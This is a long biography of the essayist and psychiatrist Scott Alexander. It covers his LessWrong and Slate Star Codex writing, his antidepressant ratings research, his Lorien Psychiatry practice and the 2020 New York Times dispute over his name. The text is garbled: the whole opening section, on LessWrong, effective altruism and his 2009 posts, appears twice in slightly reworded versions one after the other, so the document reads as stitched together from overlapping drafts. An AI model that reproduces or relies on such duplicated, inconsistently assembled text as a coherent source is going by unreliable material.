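# Scott Alexander: a professional biography, from LessWrong to Astral Codex Ten

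## Writing on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, 2009 to 2020

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and essayist. He writes long blog posts on medicine, psychology, statistics, politics and artificial intelligence (AI). His blogs have been one of the main meeting places of the rationalist community, a movement concerned with reasoning well and with risks from AI.

Alexander began posting on the community blog LessWrong in 2009, under the user name Yvain. On 12 February 2013 he launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which he wrote alongside his medical work. He took down every post on 23 June 2020 because a New York Times reporter intended to print his full name.

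LessWrong is a blog on reasoning and AI to which anyone can contribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since 2006. Its core texts are the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on how people misjudge evidence and how they might do better. The rationalist community formed among people who read these essays, argued in the comments and adopted their vocabulary.

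Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, developed in the same years. GiveWell, which rates charities, was founded in 2007. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. All three commented on LessWrong, but Alexander wrote in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, a March 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, that they had come to the site from the charity side and that it had mostly helped to spread their ideas and firm up the philosophy.

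### Yvain

Two of Alexander's April 2009 posts have the highest vote totals of anything published on LessWrong that month. *Generalizing From One Example*, of 28 April, begins with a nineteenth-century dispute over whether people literally see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they did, which Francis Galton settled with detailed questionnaires. About 5% of people had mental images as sharp as sight, about 3% had none at all, and the rest fell somewhere in between. People with imagery had assumed that everyone had it, while those without it had assumed that others were speaking in metaphor. David Berman, one of Alexander's former professors, called this the typical mind fallacy, the belief that everyone's mind has the same structure as one's own.

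Alexander thought the same mistake was common with temperament. As a boy who wanted to be left alone with a book, he thought the classmates who dragged him into rough games were bullies, while they thought he was a shy child who needed encouragement. Later, as a schoolteacher, he tried the inventive lessons he would have loved as a pupil. They failed, and he had more success with methods close to the ones he had hated. He argued that people model others on themselves, with small adjustments, and should follow the data when it shows that the model is wrong. He extended the point to social circles. A survey had found that about two thirds of high school students had cheated on tests and about a third had shoplifted. Alexander knew nobody who had done either, and spent an afternoon trying and failing to prove the survey wrong.

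The post is weakest on dating. Women he knew rejected what self-styled seduction experts said about women, but he sided with the experts because his acquaintances were not a representative sample. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the experts' reports of their own success, which he largely took on trust. He did concede that the post was getting less rigorous as it went along. The Galton story was repeated most widely, and the economics site Econlib (2012) quoted it at length three years later.

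In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, published on 9 April, Alexander questioned LessWrong members' hopes for what their techniques could achieve. He used "extreme rationality" to mean the techniques of LessWrong and similar programmes, beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He counted benefits such as money, status and discoveries, but not clarity of mind, which he agreed he had gained. Another user had asked readers to list their practical gains, and only a handful had answered. Alexander also could not find successful people in history who owed much to the formal study of reasoning. The followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had promoted a similar programme called General Semantics, had not produced an unusual number of geniuses.

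Alexander's main explanation for why better reasoning would not make people more successful was akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best. He compared willpower to the limiting reagent in a chemical reaction, because when it runs short, more rationality does not produce more success. He also argued that most people already think quite well about their own business, just as a pool player makes good shots without solving differential equations. He attributed much of the rest to luck, looks and social skill. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was nearer 0.1 than 1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field like finance. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that differences in extreme rationality account for about 1% of the variation in success.

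That number is a guess without data, and Alexander proposed an experiment. Readers would mark each conscious decision and record whether they had reasoned about it, whether the special techniques had at least a one-in-three chance of having changed the result, and whether they followed through. He had tried it for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques and often ignored his own conclusions. He admitted that the test had hardly any controls. One commenter objected that ordinary intelligent people make predictable and expensive mistakes that take little willpower to fix, such as training for years for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays or how hard it is to get. I think the commenter's argument is better for large one-off choices and Alexander's is better for habits.

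## Writing on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, 2009 to 2020

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and essayist. He writes long blog posts on medicine, psychology, statistics, politics and artificial intelligence (AI). His blogs have been among the main meeting places of the rationalist community, a movement concerned with reasoning well and with risks from AI.

Alexander began posting on the community blog LessWrong in 2009 as Yvain. On 12 February 2013 he launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which he wrote alongside his medical work. He took every post down on 23 June 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. He then left his clinic job and founded a low-cost private practice called Lorien Psychiatry. In January 2021 he published his surname, Siskind, and on the 21st he launched a second blog, Astral Codex Ten, on Substack. In April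 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of AI development he helped write. He was still blogging in late 2026.

LessWrong is a blog on reasoning and AI that anyone can contribute to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since 2006. Its core texts are the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on how people misjudge evidence and how they might judge it better. The rationalist community formed from people who read these essays, argued in the comments and adopted the vocabulary.

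Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, developed in the same years. GiveWell, which rates charities, dates from 2007. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. All three men commented on LessWrong, but Alexander wrote in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong*, published on Slate Star Codex in March 2014, that they had come to the site from the charity side. He thought LessWrong had mostly helped to spread ideas and strengthen the philosophy.

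### Yvain

Two of Alexander's posts from April 2009 have the highest vote totals of anything on LessWrong from that month. *Generalizing From One Example*, of 28 April, begins with a nineteenth-century dispute over whether people literally see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they did. Francis Galton settled it with detailed questionnaires, finding that about 5% of people had mental images as sharp as sight, about 3% had none, and the rest fell in between. People with and without imagery had each assumed that everyone else was like them, and those without it had decided that others were speaking in metaphor. David Berman, one of Alexander's old professors, called this the typical mind fallacy, the belief that everyone's mind is structured like one's own.

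Alexander thought people made the same mistake about temperament. As a boy who wanted to be left alone with a book, he thought the classmates who dragged him into rough games were bullies, while they thought he was a shy child who needed encouragement. Later, as a schoolteacher, he tried the inventive lessons he would have loved as a pupil. They failed, and methods close to those he had hated worked. He argued that people model others on themselves with small adjustments, and that they should follow the data when it shows the model is wrong. He extended the point to social circles. A survey had found that about two thirds of high school students had cheated on tests and about a third had shoplifted. Alexander knew nobody who had done either, and spent an afternoon looking for proof that the survey was wrong but found none.

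The post is weakest on dating. Women he knew rejected what self-styled seduction experts said about women, and he sided with the experts, arguing that his acquaintances were not a representative sample. That is fair, but the experts' reports of their own success are no more representative, and he mostly took them on trust. He conceded that the post was getting less rigorous as it went along. The economics site Econlib (2012) quoted the Galton story at length three years later.

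*Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, published on 9 April, challenged LessWrong's hopes for itself. Alexander used "extreme rationality" to mean the techniques of LessWrong and similar programmes, beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He counted benefits such as money, status and discoveries, but not clarity of mind, which he agreed he had gained. Another user had asked readers to list their practical gains, and only a handful had answered. Alexander also could not find a tendency for successful people in history to have studied reasoning formally. The followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had promoted a similar programme called General Semantics, had not produced an unusual number of geniuses.

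Alexander's main explanation for why better reasoning would not make people more successful was akrasia, the failure to do what one has judged best. He compared willpower to the limiting reagent in a chemical reaction, since adding more rationality does not help if willpower is what runs short. He also argued that most people already think quite well about their own business, just as a pool player makes good shots without solving differential equations, and that height, hairstyle and social skills affect success too. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was nearer 0.1 than 1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field like finance. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that differences in extreme rationality account for about 1% of the variation in success.

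That number is a guess not based on data, and Alexander proposed an experiment. Readers would mark down every conscious decision and note whether they had reasoned about it, whether the special techniques had at least a one-in-three chance of having changed the result, and whether they then did what they had decided. He had tried it for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques and often ignored his own conclusions. He admitted that the test had hardly any controls. One commenter objected that intelligent people make predictable, serious mistakes that take little willpower to fix, such as training for years for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays or how hard it is to get. The objection is strongest for large one-off choices like that one, while Alexander's point about willpower holds up better for daily habits.

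Five years later, in the 2014 retrospective, he was warmer about what the community had achieved, though he judged it by a different measure: how much LessWrong's users had not known when they started. The Sequences had shocked and excited him when he read them after taking a philosophy degree with honours, but now they looked to him like a well-written introductory course. Early users had been puzzled that people act against their own beliefs, until someone brought up hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Few had heard of decision theory, and hardly anyone had worried that published medical findings might fail to replicate. On the practical side, Slate Star Codex reported that 30% of LessWrong's users called themselves effective altruists and that together they gave over a million dollars a year. The share was lower in LessWrong's own 2016 survey, at 21.7%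 (664 of 3,060 respondents).

This is a participant's account, and much of what he lists was new only to LessWrong readers. Yudkowsky himself estimated in the comments that about 15% of the Sequences was original.

### How a Slate Star Codex post worked

By then Alexander had moved most of his writing to his own blog, and much of the rationalist community's attention had shifted there too. Many of the posts review books, usually on medicine or the social sciences. Others review the scientific literature on a single question, some under the heading "Much More Than You Wanted To Know". Some posts open with an "epistemic status" line, in which Alexander states how confident he is in what follows, so that readers can tell a worked-out position from speculation.

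*Face Masks*, published on Slate Star Codex on 23 March 2020, is a good example of Alexander's literature reviews, although it has no epistemic status line and he states his doubts study by study. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was then advising the public against wearing masks. Alexander began with two points that both sides accepted, that surgical masks help to stop sick people infecting others and that tight-fitting N95 respirators protect trained wearers. He then confined himself to the disputed question of whether a surgical mask protects its wearer.

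The first evidence came from past epidemics. In a Hanoi hospital during the SARS outbreak, three of the four workers who fell ill had gone without masks, compared with one of the 26 who stayed well. On a flight from New York to China that carried passengers with swine flu, none of the nine people who caught it had worn a mask, while 47% of the 32 healthy passengers had. Alexander called this an especially bad kind of study. People who fall ill may remember wearing masks less often than they did, and those who wear masks consistently probably also wash their hands.

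Randomised trials avoid that problem, but their results looked bad for masks. In nine trials, doctors had asked some families of flu patients to wear masks and left other families alone. Researchers who compared the families as assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis) found no benefit in any trial. But only about a fifth of the people in the mask groups had worn the masks at all consistently. Three of the trials also included a per-protocol analysis, which counts only those who followed instructions, and all three found that masks helped. Alexander leaned towards the per-protocol results, and his conclusion depends heavily on that judgement, though he acknowledged that people who follow instructions differ from people who do not, so the comparison is no longer properly random.

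Laboratory studies supported the same conclusion. Typically, 1 to 5% of virus-sized particles got through a respirator, compared with 10 to 50% through a surgical mask. In practice the respirator's advantage may disappear, because 65% of health workers in one Californian study wore theirs incorrectly, only slightly below the 76% rate among the public.

He ended by asking people not to buy masks while hospitals were short of them. He thought they should consider wearing one on the subway or in crowded buildings, where it would "most likely" help, once the shortage was over. He had suspected the CDC of lying to protect supplies, but the agency had given the same advice in 2009, long before any shortage, and he wrote that he owed it an apology. He proposed instead that medical bodies say "not effective" when they mean "not proven effective", much as a court says "not guilty". He had no document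 to support this and said he was not sure of it.

One reader complained that Alexander had picked the wrong question, because if everyone agreed that masks protect other people, that was reason enough for everyone to wear one. This is hard to rebut as an argument about public policy, though an individual deciding whether to wear a mask still wants an answer to Alexander's question. Other readers asked about cloth masks. On 31 March, in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2020), he discussed the only randomised trial of them. The trial's published conclusion was that cloth masks were probably harmful on balance. Alexander found this alarming because millions of people were about to wear them, and he called for someone with more statistical knowledge to review the trial.

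### Lizardmen, outrage and neoreaction

*Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, a 2013 Slate Star Codex essay, discusses a telephone poll in which Public Policy Polling asked Americans whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Four per cent pressed the key for yes and another 7% the key for "not sure". The Atlantic ran a headline about 12 million Americans based on the result, as Stafford recounts in *The Lizardman constant*. Alexander thought it more likely that some people had pressed the wrong key, some had gone along with the pollster, and others were annoyed at the call or joking.

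A few stray answers like these do little harm to a poll on a common opinion, but they can outnumber the sincere answers in a poll on a rare one. *Lizardmen are Not Constant*, a primer on survey data, gives a hypothetical example in which 0.5% of people really think the Earth is flat, but 40 out of 1,000 say so in an online poll. Only about five of the 40 are believers, and the other 35 are noise. The margin of error on the 4% is roughly one percentage point, so a pollster who trusted it would put the true figure at 3% or more, at least six times too high. If real belief then doubled to 1%, the poll result would rise from 4% to about 4.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

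Alexander proposed adding a control question that nobody could sincerely answer yes to, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Pollsters would then subtract the percentage who said yes from every other result. He did a rough version himself. In the same sample, 13% had called Obama the Anti-Christ, and subtracting the 4% who said they believed in lizardmen left 9% who might partly mean it. He thought even they might only be expressing dislike of Obama. The subtraction assumes that nobody believes in lizardmen and that insincere answers are equally common on every question. The primer disputes the second assumption, because the rate of insincere answers depends on the kind of survey and is sometimes negligible.

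People who use the phrase tend to forget this. McNeill (2026) took it to mean that roughly 4% of people will agree with any statement in any poll, after reading a Reason article about a Reuters/Ipsos survey. In that survey, 4% of Americans favoured seizing Greenland by military force, and some of them may well have held that view.

"The Toxoplasma of Rage", which *Slate Star Codex Abridged* dates to 17 December 2014, tries to explain why campaigns so often become known for their worst cases. The New Statesman reprinted it in January 2015 as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*. Alexander argued that everyone has heard of the animal rights group PETA because its stunts start fights, while the more responsible Vegan Outreach is unknown. He also argued that defending a doubtful case shows more commitment to a cause than agreeing with an obvious one, so doubtful cases spread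 and create opponents as they go. His main example was the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, which divided Americans for months. The death of Eric Garner, in which most white people with an opinion sided with the victim, at first drew little notice. During the Ferguson controversy, the share of white people confident that the police treat the races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Alexander attributed this to spite, but the pollsters had asked about people's local police, who, he acknowledged, may have looked good by comparison. The title refers to a parasite that passes between rats and cats, and he suggested that an angry idea can likewise live off two hostile camps at once.

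Slate Star Codex's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) answers neoreaction, a small online movement that wanted a return to monarchy and traditional society. Alexander had already summarized its ideas and worried that he had made them sound too good. In the FAQ he argued that the claim that modern life is in decline had to be supported by long-running trends across several countries. Most of the claim failed that test. The Victorian murder rate in England was between 1 and 2 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.2 in modern Britain, and happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. His argument about suicide is weaker, because he blamed the recession for an American rise that ran from 1999 to 2010, though the recession began only at the end of 2007. In March 2014 he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed every statement in the FAQ and that its first part, on decline,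 was weaker than it should be. Ten years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he described the movement as a few hundred people playing at monarchy online and called the fascination with it a mistake. Critics of the blog's politics have viewed his interest in the subject less favorably.

He also wrote fiction. "Sort By Controversial" is a short story about statements so divisive that they tear groups apart, and readers took the term "scissor statement" from it. He published *Unsong*, a novel that draws on Jewish mysticism, in instalments online and released a revised edition in May 2024.

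### Readership

By June 2020 Slate Star Codex had 1,557 posts, and an e-book of the whole blog runs to more than nine thousand pages. The New Yorker wrote that July that this volume made the blog hard to summarise. It called Alexander's fiction "delightfully weird" and his arguments "often counterintuitive and brilliant". In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who supported Alexander in his dispute with the New York Times, credited the blog's popularity to its "wit, humor, charity, and self-doubt".

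In the toxoplasma essay, Alexander reported that his posts on charity, which he considered his most useful, drew about 2,000 views each, while the most inflammatory kind drew about 16,000. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), a reader studied the comment sections and counted 24,485 people other than Alexander who had commented on his posts. Many more presumably read without commenting.

The best numbers on the blog's influence come from surveys that asked effective altruists how they had first heard of the movement. *EA Survey 2017 Series* ranked the blog fourth, behind personal contact, LessWrong and a catch-all category of other books, articles and blog posts, and just ahead of 80,000 Hours, but cautioned that some respondents were trying to remember many years back. The blog's share was about 5% in 2018 and 6.8% in 2019, or about 145 of the 2,137 people who answered the question.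 Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reported that it had fallen by between 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points.

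## Psychiatric training, practice and the pen name

Alexander was training or working as a psychiatrist for nearly all the years he wrote Slate Star Codex. After his philosophy degree, he studied medicine at University College Cork in Ireland and graduated in 2012, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Scott Alexander*. He did his residency at St. Mary Mercy Hospital in Michigan, then joined Pacific Coast Psychiatric Associates (now LifeStance Health) in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also worked as a senior health researcher for MetaMed, a medical consulting company.

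The encyclopedia gives no dates for the residency, but Alexander wrote in *Reflections From The Halfway Point* that it was four years long. He lost a year before it began, so he probably started in mid-2013 and finished in mid-2017. A September 2017 paper still lists the Michigan hospital as his affiliation, and EA Forum cites a 2018 staff page from the California clinic.

### The failed match

New doctors in the United States get their residencies through a yearly system called the match. Applicants interview at hospitals and rank them, the hospitals rank the applicants, and an algorithm uses both sets of rankings to assign applicants to hospitals. An applicant who doesn't get a post usually has to wait a year and try again.

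Alexander blogged under his real name in the early 2010s, according to *Still Alive*, the January 2021 post that opened Astral Codex Ten. The interviewer for the job he most wanted had looked him up and found the blog, and asked pointed questions about whether keeping one made him irresponsible and unprofessional. Alexander says there was nothing controversial on it. He did not get that job or several others he had thought were certain, and he came close to giving up on medicine.

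Before the next round he deleted the blog, removed what traces he could and started again under a pseudonym. He left up some older material that mentioned his real name, so that a casual searcher would find it instead of the new blog. A hospital hired him the following year.

This story comes from Alexander himself, and part of it is his guess. One interviewer brought up the blog, but Alexander could not know why the other hospitals rejected him. Graduates of foreign medical schools also do considerably worse in the match than graduates of American ones.

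A few weeks later, Alexander gave a different history in *Statement on New York Times Article*. He wrote that he had started a blog in college under his first and middle names, to stay anonymous, and had kept writing it through medical school and residency. This version leaves out the real-name blog and its deletion. Both accounts could be true if he had more than one blog and combined them in the later one. He had certainly kept an early blog on LiveJournal, and he had been writing as Yvain since 2009. The failed match is therefore a better explanation for why he guarded his surname than for where the name "Scott Alexander" came from.

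### The therapist as a blank slate

Alexander also had a clinical reason for anonymity. In some kinds of psychotherapy, patients react to the therapist as if he or she were someone else in their lives, such as a distant father or an abusive boyfriend, and the therapist uses those reactions to understand them. Alexander wrote that therapists are therefore supposed to be blank slates. If a patient has read the therapist's opinions on politics and religion, the therapist has more trouble telling whether a reaction comes from the patient's past or from those opinions. One of Alexander's professors stopped displaying anything personal in his office after a patient asked whether the children in a photograph there were his. Alexander called him an extreme case, but said all psychiatrists think about the problem.

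In the February statement, Alexander said that, in the standard view of his profession, an overly personal relationship with a psychiatrist interferes with care. That is truer of therapies descended from psychoanalysis than of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist openly teaches techniques for changing habits of thought.

Medication management depends much less on the psychiatrist being a blank slate. The psychiatrist needs to know about symptoms, doses and side effects, and the drug does not work through what the patient imagines about the prescriber. A patient who dislikes the doctor's opinions might still hold things back. In September 2020, Alexander told readers he was considering a private practice built around medication, without the kinds of psychotherapy he worried were "ethically incompatible with being a public figure".

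Until then, Alexander had kept his identity only loosely secret. He wanted to stop patients and employers from finding the blog by quickly searching his name, but he admitted that a determined reader could identify him. He had published research under his real name, including a paper that grew out of a blog post.

### From blog post to journal paper

*Prescriptions, Paradoxes, and Perversities*, which Alexander posted on 30 April 2015 while he was a resident, compares patients' ratings of 23 antidepressants with the year each drug came on the market. He collected ratings from five websites and dropped two sites that mixed ratings for different illnesses. The other three mostly agreed, with correlations of around 0.7, so he averaged them. The correlation between a drug's average rating and its release year was −0.71, meaning that patients tended to like newer drugs less. Nardil and Parnate,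 from 1960 and 1961, ranked first and second, and Viibryd, from 2011, ranked last. Doctors' ratings, which came from a sixth site, had no reliable relationship with patients' ratings.

Nardil and Parnate are monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAOIs), which doctors now mostly save for patients whom other drugs have failed. Those patients are the hardest to treat, so one would expect worse ratings. Alexander looked for biases that might have raised them instead. One possibility was that people taking an MAOI had tried a dozen drugs and stayed on the one that worked. He replied that Prozac had been on sale for 25 years and should have had the same advantage. I don't find this convincing, because Prozac is often the first drug a patient tries and an MAOI almost never is.

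He then added drugs for psychosis, epilepsy, diabetes and high blood pressure, for a total of 55,498 ratings of 74 drugs. Doctors and patients now disagreed significantly (a correlation of −0.34), but the preference for older drugs held only in psychiatry. Alexander took this as a sign that the preference was real, since a flaw in the ratings ought to affect every kind of drug. However, the order in which psychiatrists try antidepressants could still have skewed the psychiatric ratings alone.

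Alexander suspected that commercial incentives were part of the reason. Companies pay for most drug research and have little reason to test medicines whose patents have expired. He knew of only one trial that directly compared an MAOI with a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), the modern class that includes Prozac. It found Nardil no better than Prozac, and Prozac's maker, Eli Lilly, had funded it. A commenter objected that a rival company would profit from showing that Prozac was worse than an old drug. Alexander answered that the rivals also sold SSRIs, which doctors assumed were all much alike, so the bad result would have reflected badly on their own products.

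He also roughly estimated the benefit lost because doctors avoided MAOIs. He assumed that the drugs kill one person per 100,000 patients a year, that a third of depressed patients have a subtype called atypical depression, and that MAOIs help an extra 25% of those. Giving 100,000 patients an MAOI instead of a standard antidepressant would then cause one death and cure about 8,250 people who would otherwise have stayed ill. The result depends almost entirely on the 25% figure. The evidence comparing MAOIs with modern drugs was mostly indirect, from trials that had tested each class against a third drug.

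Alexander warned at the start of the post that he was not a pharmacologist, researcher or statistician, and at the end he asked for someone with the right credentials to help publish it. Two years later, *Higher patient satisfaction with antidepressants correlates with earlier drug release dates* (Siskind, Aydin and colleagues, 2017) reported a larger analysis in Pharmacology Research & Perspectives. Alexander and Roland Aydin designed the study, and Aydin did most of the writing.

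The pattern held, though it was weaker in places. Among patients who gave their condition as major depression, ratings were about 0.4 points out of 10 lower for each decade later that regulators approved a brand (a correlation of −0.56). Among those who said only "depression", they were 0.2 points lower (−0.30). When the researchers grouped brands by active ingredient, the correlation for "depression" was no longer statistically significant, while the one for major depression strengthened to −0.77.

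Siskind and colleagues argued that studying only antidepressants avoided the known problem that patients may rate addictive drugs highly for the wrong reason. But their ranking for depression has tramadol, an opioid painkiller, second and the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) fifth. Niacin, a vitamin, is first. They were more careful about how the ratings could be used, proposing them as a cheap way to pick drugs for proper trials. They acknowledged that hard-to-treat patients who review one failed drug after another could account for part of the effect.

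### Lorien Psychiatry

In 2020, after the dispute with the New York Times made him widely known, people began calling the clinic to try to get Alexander fired. His employers were willing to try to keep him, but he did not think he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure, and he did not want them to deal with more calls. By September they had agreed that he would leave gradually. Income from Substack then let him take a chance on starting his own practice.

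He meant Lorien Psychiatry partly as an experiment on cost disease, the tendency of services such as health care and education to become much more expensive without becoming much better. The best-known explanation, from the economist William Baumol, is that pay in these fields has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising. Alexander wrote that American health care cost four times as much per person as it had a generation earlier, and that he had many theories about why. He planned to test them by trying to give uninsured people excellent care for a quarter of what anyone else charged. Success would suggest that much of the usual price pays for things patients can do without. It would also be evidence that Baumol's explanation is incomplete, since Lorien saves on the doctor's labor only by using less of his time.

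Patients pay a flat monthly fee for a single plan, which is offered at three prices. The standard price has been $50. The plan covers a 40-minute first appointment and a 20-minute appointment each month after that, all by video, as well as messages and urgent appointments. Patients must be adults who live in California and have no personal connection to Alexander. He prefers that people who are often psychotic or acutely suicidal see someone in person. He does not offer psychotherapy or assessments for use in court. At first he took only patients who were moving with him from the clinic. Lorien's conditions do not exclude people merely for having read his work, but in January 2021 he was turning blog readers away.

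These rules help keep the price down because Lorien mostly leaves patients in crisis to others, and those patients take up far more of a psychiatrist's time than patients who are stable on their medication. A fair test of the aim would be to compare Lorien's fee with what other psychiatrists charge for the same limited service.

Alexander gave his fullest account of the practice's finances in *From The Mailbag* in October 2022. He wrote that he had first planned to charge $35 a month and had calculated that a 40-hour week would bring in a normal psychiatrist's salary of about $200,000. The calculation works if he sees three patients an hour and each comes once a month, for a total of about 480 patients. He actually earned about two thirds of what he expected, so he raised the price to $50. If $35 was supposed to be a quarter of the usual price, $50 is a little over a third.

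He also found that he did not want to spend 40 hours a week on psychiatry, which was more stressful than blogging and paid much less per hour. He was working about ten hours a week, which should have brought in $75,000 a year at full price with every slot filled, but he was making about $40,000. Paperwork, emails and arguments with insurers took up part of the time. Some patients missed appointments, and he could not bring himself to charge them. Others got a discount because they could not afford the full price, or still paid the original $35 rate.

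At the same rate, full-time work would earn $160,000 a year, and Alexander thought stricter billing might raise that to $200,000. But he was not sure he could handle four times as many patients, or that they would stay if he enforced the fees. He concluded that his data were consistent with the model working but did not prove it. I think that is right, and his blog income weakens the test further, because a doctor living on Lorien's earnings could not be so relaxed about unpaid bills. He did not mention the practice's running costs or how many of his patients were uninsured, the group he had set out to help.

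He seems to have had a little over a hundred patients. In April 2021 he forecast a 90% chance of having at least 100 patients and a 20% chance of having at least 150, according to *Lorien*, a page in an index of the Astral Codex Ten archive. His $75,000 figure from the following year implies about 125.

Lorien was still running in early 2023, when Alexander used *Open Thread 265* to look for another California psychiatrist to cover for him briefly. It is unclear whether Lorien still takes new patients. In *Ask Me Anything (2/2025)*, Alexander (2025) invited questions from subscribers and was happy to discuss the theory of psychiatry, but asked them not to seek diagnosis or treatment from him.

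Lorien's website also has free guides to mental health problems and treatments. In *Peer Review Request*, Alexander posted a draft guide to depression and asked the blog's readers for corrections, disagreements about the evidence and accounts of what had or hadn't helped. The draft recommends a version of the Mediterranean diet, citing a trial whose result would make it three to four times as effective as the average antidepressant. Alexander doubted that figure because people know what they are eating, so a diet trial cannot have a proper placebo group. In trials with poor placebo controls, antidepressants also look three to four times better than they really are. He posted similar requests for other guides, including one on ketamine. By October 2022 he had let the collection lapse because he kept putting other writing first.

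## The New York Times dispute and the move to Astral Codex Ten

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, began asking people in and around the rationalist community for interviews. A Slate Star Codex reader had suggested the blog to him. In the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) recalled that Metz had described a mostly positive piece about an "interesting gathering place for people in tech" that had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus.

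Alexander and Metz never got as far as an interview. Alexander started by asking whether the article would include his real name, and Metz checked with his editor. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that Metz then told him the paper could not run the piece without the name and that he was very sorry. Alexander believed him. Eight months later, Alexander dated Metz's approach to "early 2020", but his own post from the time and Metz's article both put it in June.

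Alexander took the blog down late on Monday 22 June and explained why in a post dated 23 June. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote, as quoted by CoinDesk. He promised to restore everything if the Times agreed not to name him and to rethink its approach to doxing, the publication of people's identities against their wishes. Slate Star Codex had been getting about 20,000 visits a day. By January, 513,000 people had read the farewell post.

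He also asked supporters for a petition. Ben Pace, Rob Bensinger and a third organiser set up *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, which urged the paper to "respect Scott Alexander's request to not reveal his real name". Sarah Haider and the essayist Tanner Greer, who had started their own petition, joined them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham signed early, and more than 6,000 people signed within a few days. Alexander later gave the total as 7,500, and Aaronson as 8,000. Alexander had told readers to be polite, but not all of them were. Metz later wrote in his article that he woke the next morning to a torrent of online abuse, and that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

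The Times would not discuss its plans. Its spokeswoman Eileen Murphy told The Desk (*Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow*, 2020) that when reporting on newsworthy or influential people, the paper aimed to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* reported that Times staff disagreed over the decision. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander offering to explain the rules, and each gave him a different explanation.

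In July he put the old posts back online with comments turned off, accidentally sending about 300 emails to each of 5,000 people. On 13 September he told readers that he had heard nothing from the Times, though someone from the paper had approached an acquaintance of his in August. Strangers were now posting his surname on Twitter to harass him, and Alexander concluded that "maintaining anonymity is a losing battle". He left the clinic, took advice on his physical security and published the name himself on 21 January 2021, in the first post on Astral Codex Ten. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February.

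### The argument over the name

Alexander's reasons in June were mostly practical. He worried about the effect on his patients, and he was afraid of people who disliked him. The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger, Causing Him To Shutter* quotes his account of this fear at length. He had received death threats, and someone on an anti-psychiatry forum had offered a bounty for information that could bring him down. He had also heard of a Slate Star Codex user who blamed using a real name on the blog for a "swatting", a hoax call that sends armed police to the victim's home. Alexander lived with ten housemates, including a three-year-old and an infant.

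By January he no longer claimed that any of this put him in exceptional danger. He thought the people threatening him were unlikely to act, and he disliked death threats about as much as anyone would. He wrote that anonymity had let him feel "safe and comfortable" but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". He felt bad that he might have recruited his readers on false pretences.

In January, Alexander argued instead about the burden of proof. He thought the Times assumed it had a right to print names and expected him to earn an exemption by proving he was a perfect victim. "I start with the right to anonymity," he replied, arguing that a newspaper needs a real public interest to override it. He didn't think influence was enough. Most influential bloggers, he argued, started with a handful of readers and never planned on more, so no anonymous writer would be safe if influence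 cancelled the right to privacy. He had heard from transgender bloggers who feared exposure and from a socialist blogger who worried about employers. Other readers told him about Richard Horton, an English police officer whose prize-winning blog ended after The Times of London exposed him.

Writing for the New Statesman, Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander’s*, found important differences between the two cases. Horton could write about front-line policing only because he was a police officer, while Alexander could have written most of his posts without being a psychiatrist. The London paper had also hacked Horton's email, whereas Jackson found Alexander's surname legitimately in about 30 minutes.

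Alexander's most general evidence was a poll in which 62% of respondents were afraid to express their political beliefs and 32% worried that their views could get them fired. The poll helps explain why people want anonymity, but it does not show that a near-absolute right to it would do more good than harm. Alexander did not estimate how much abuse or fraud such a right would protect.

Some journalists who wrote to him argued the opposite. They said that reporting means revealing things that were not public, often against the wishes of the people concerned, and that reporters have always tried to identify figures such as Deep Throat, the Watergate informant, or the inventor of Bitcoin. They argued that a blogger with readers like Paul Graham had become that kind of figure. Metz said much the same in March 2024 to the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis, who published an edited transcript as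 *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024). Metz thought that once someone is influential enough to write about, a newspaper should withhold facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He said of the ethics of psychiatry, "that's his issue, not mine".

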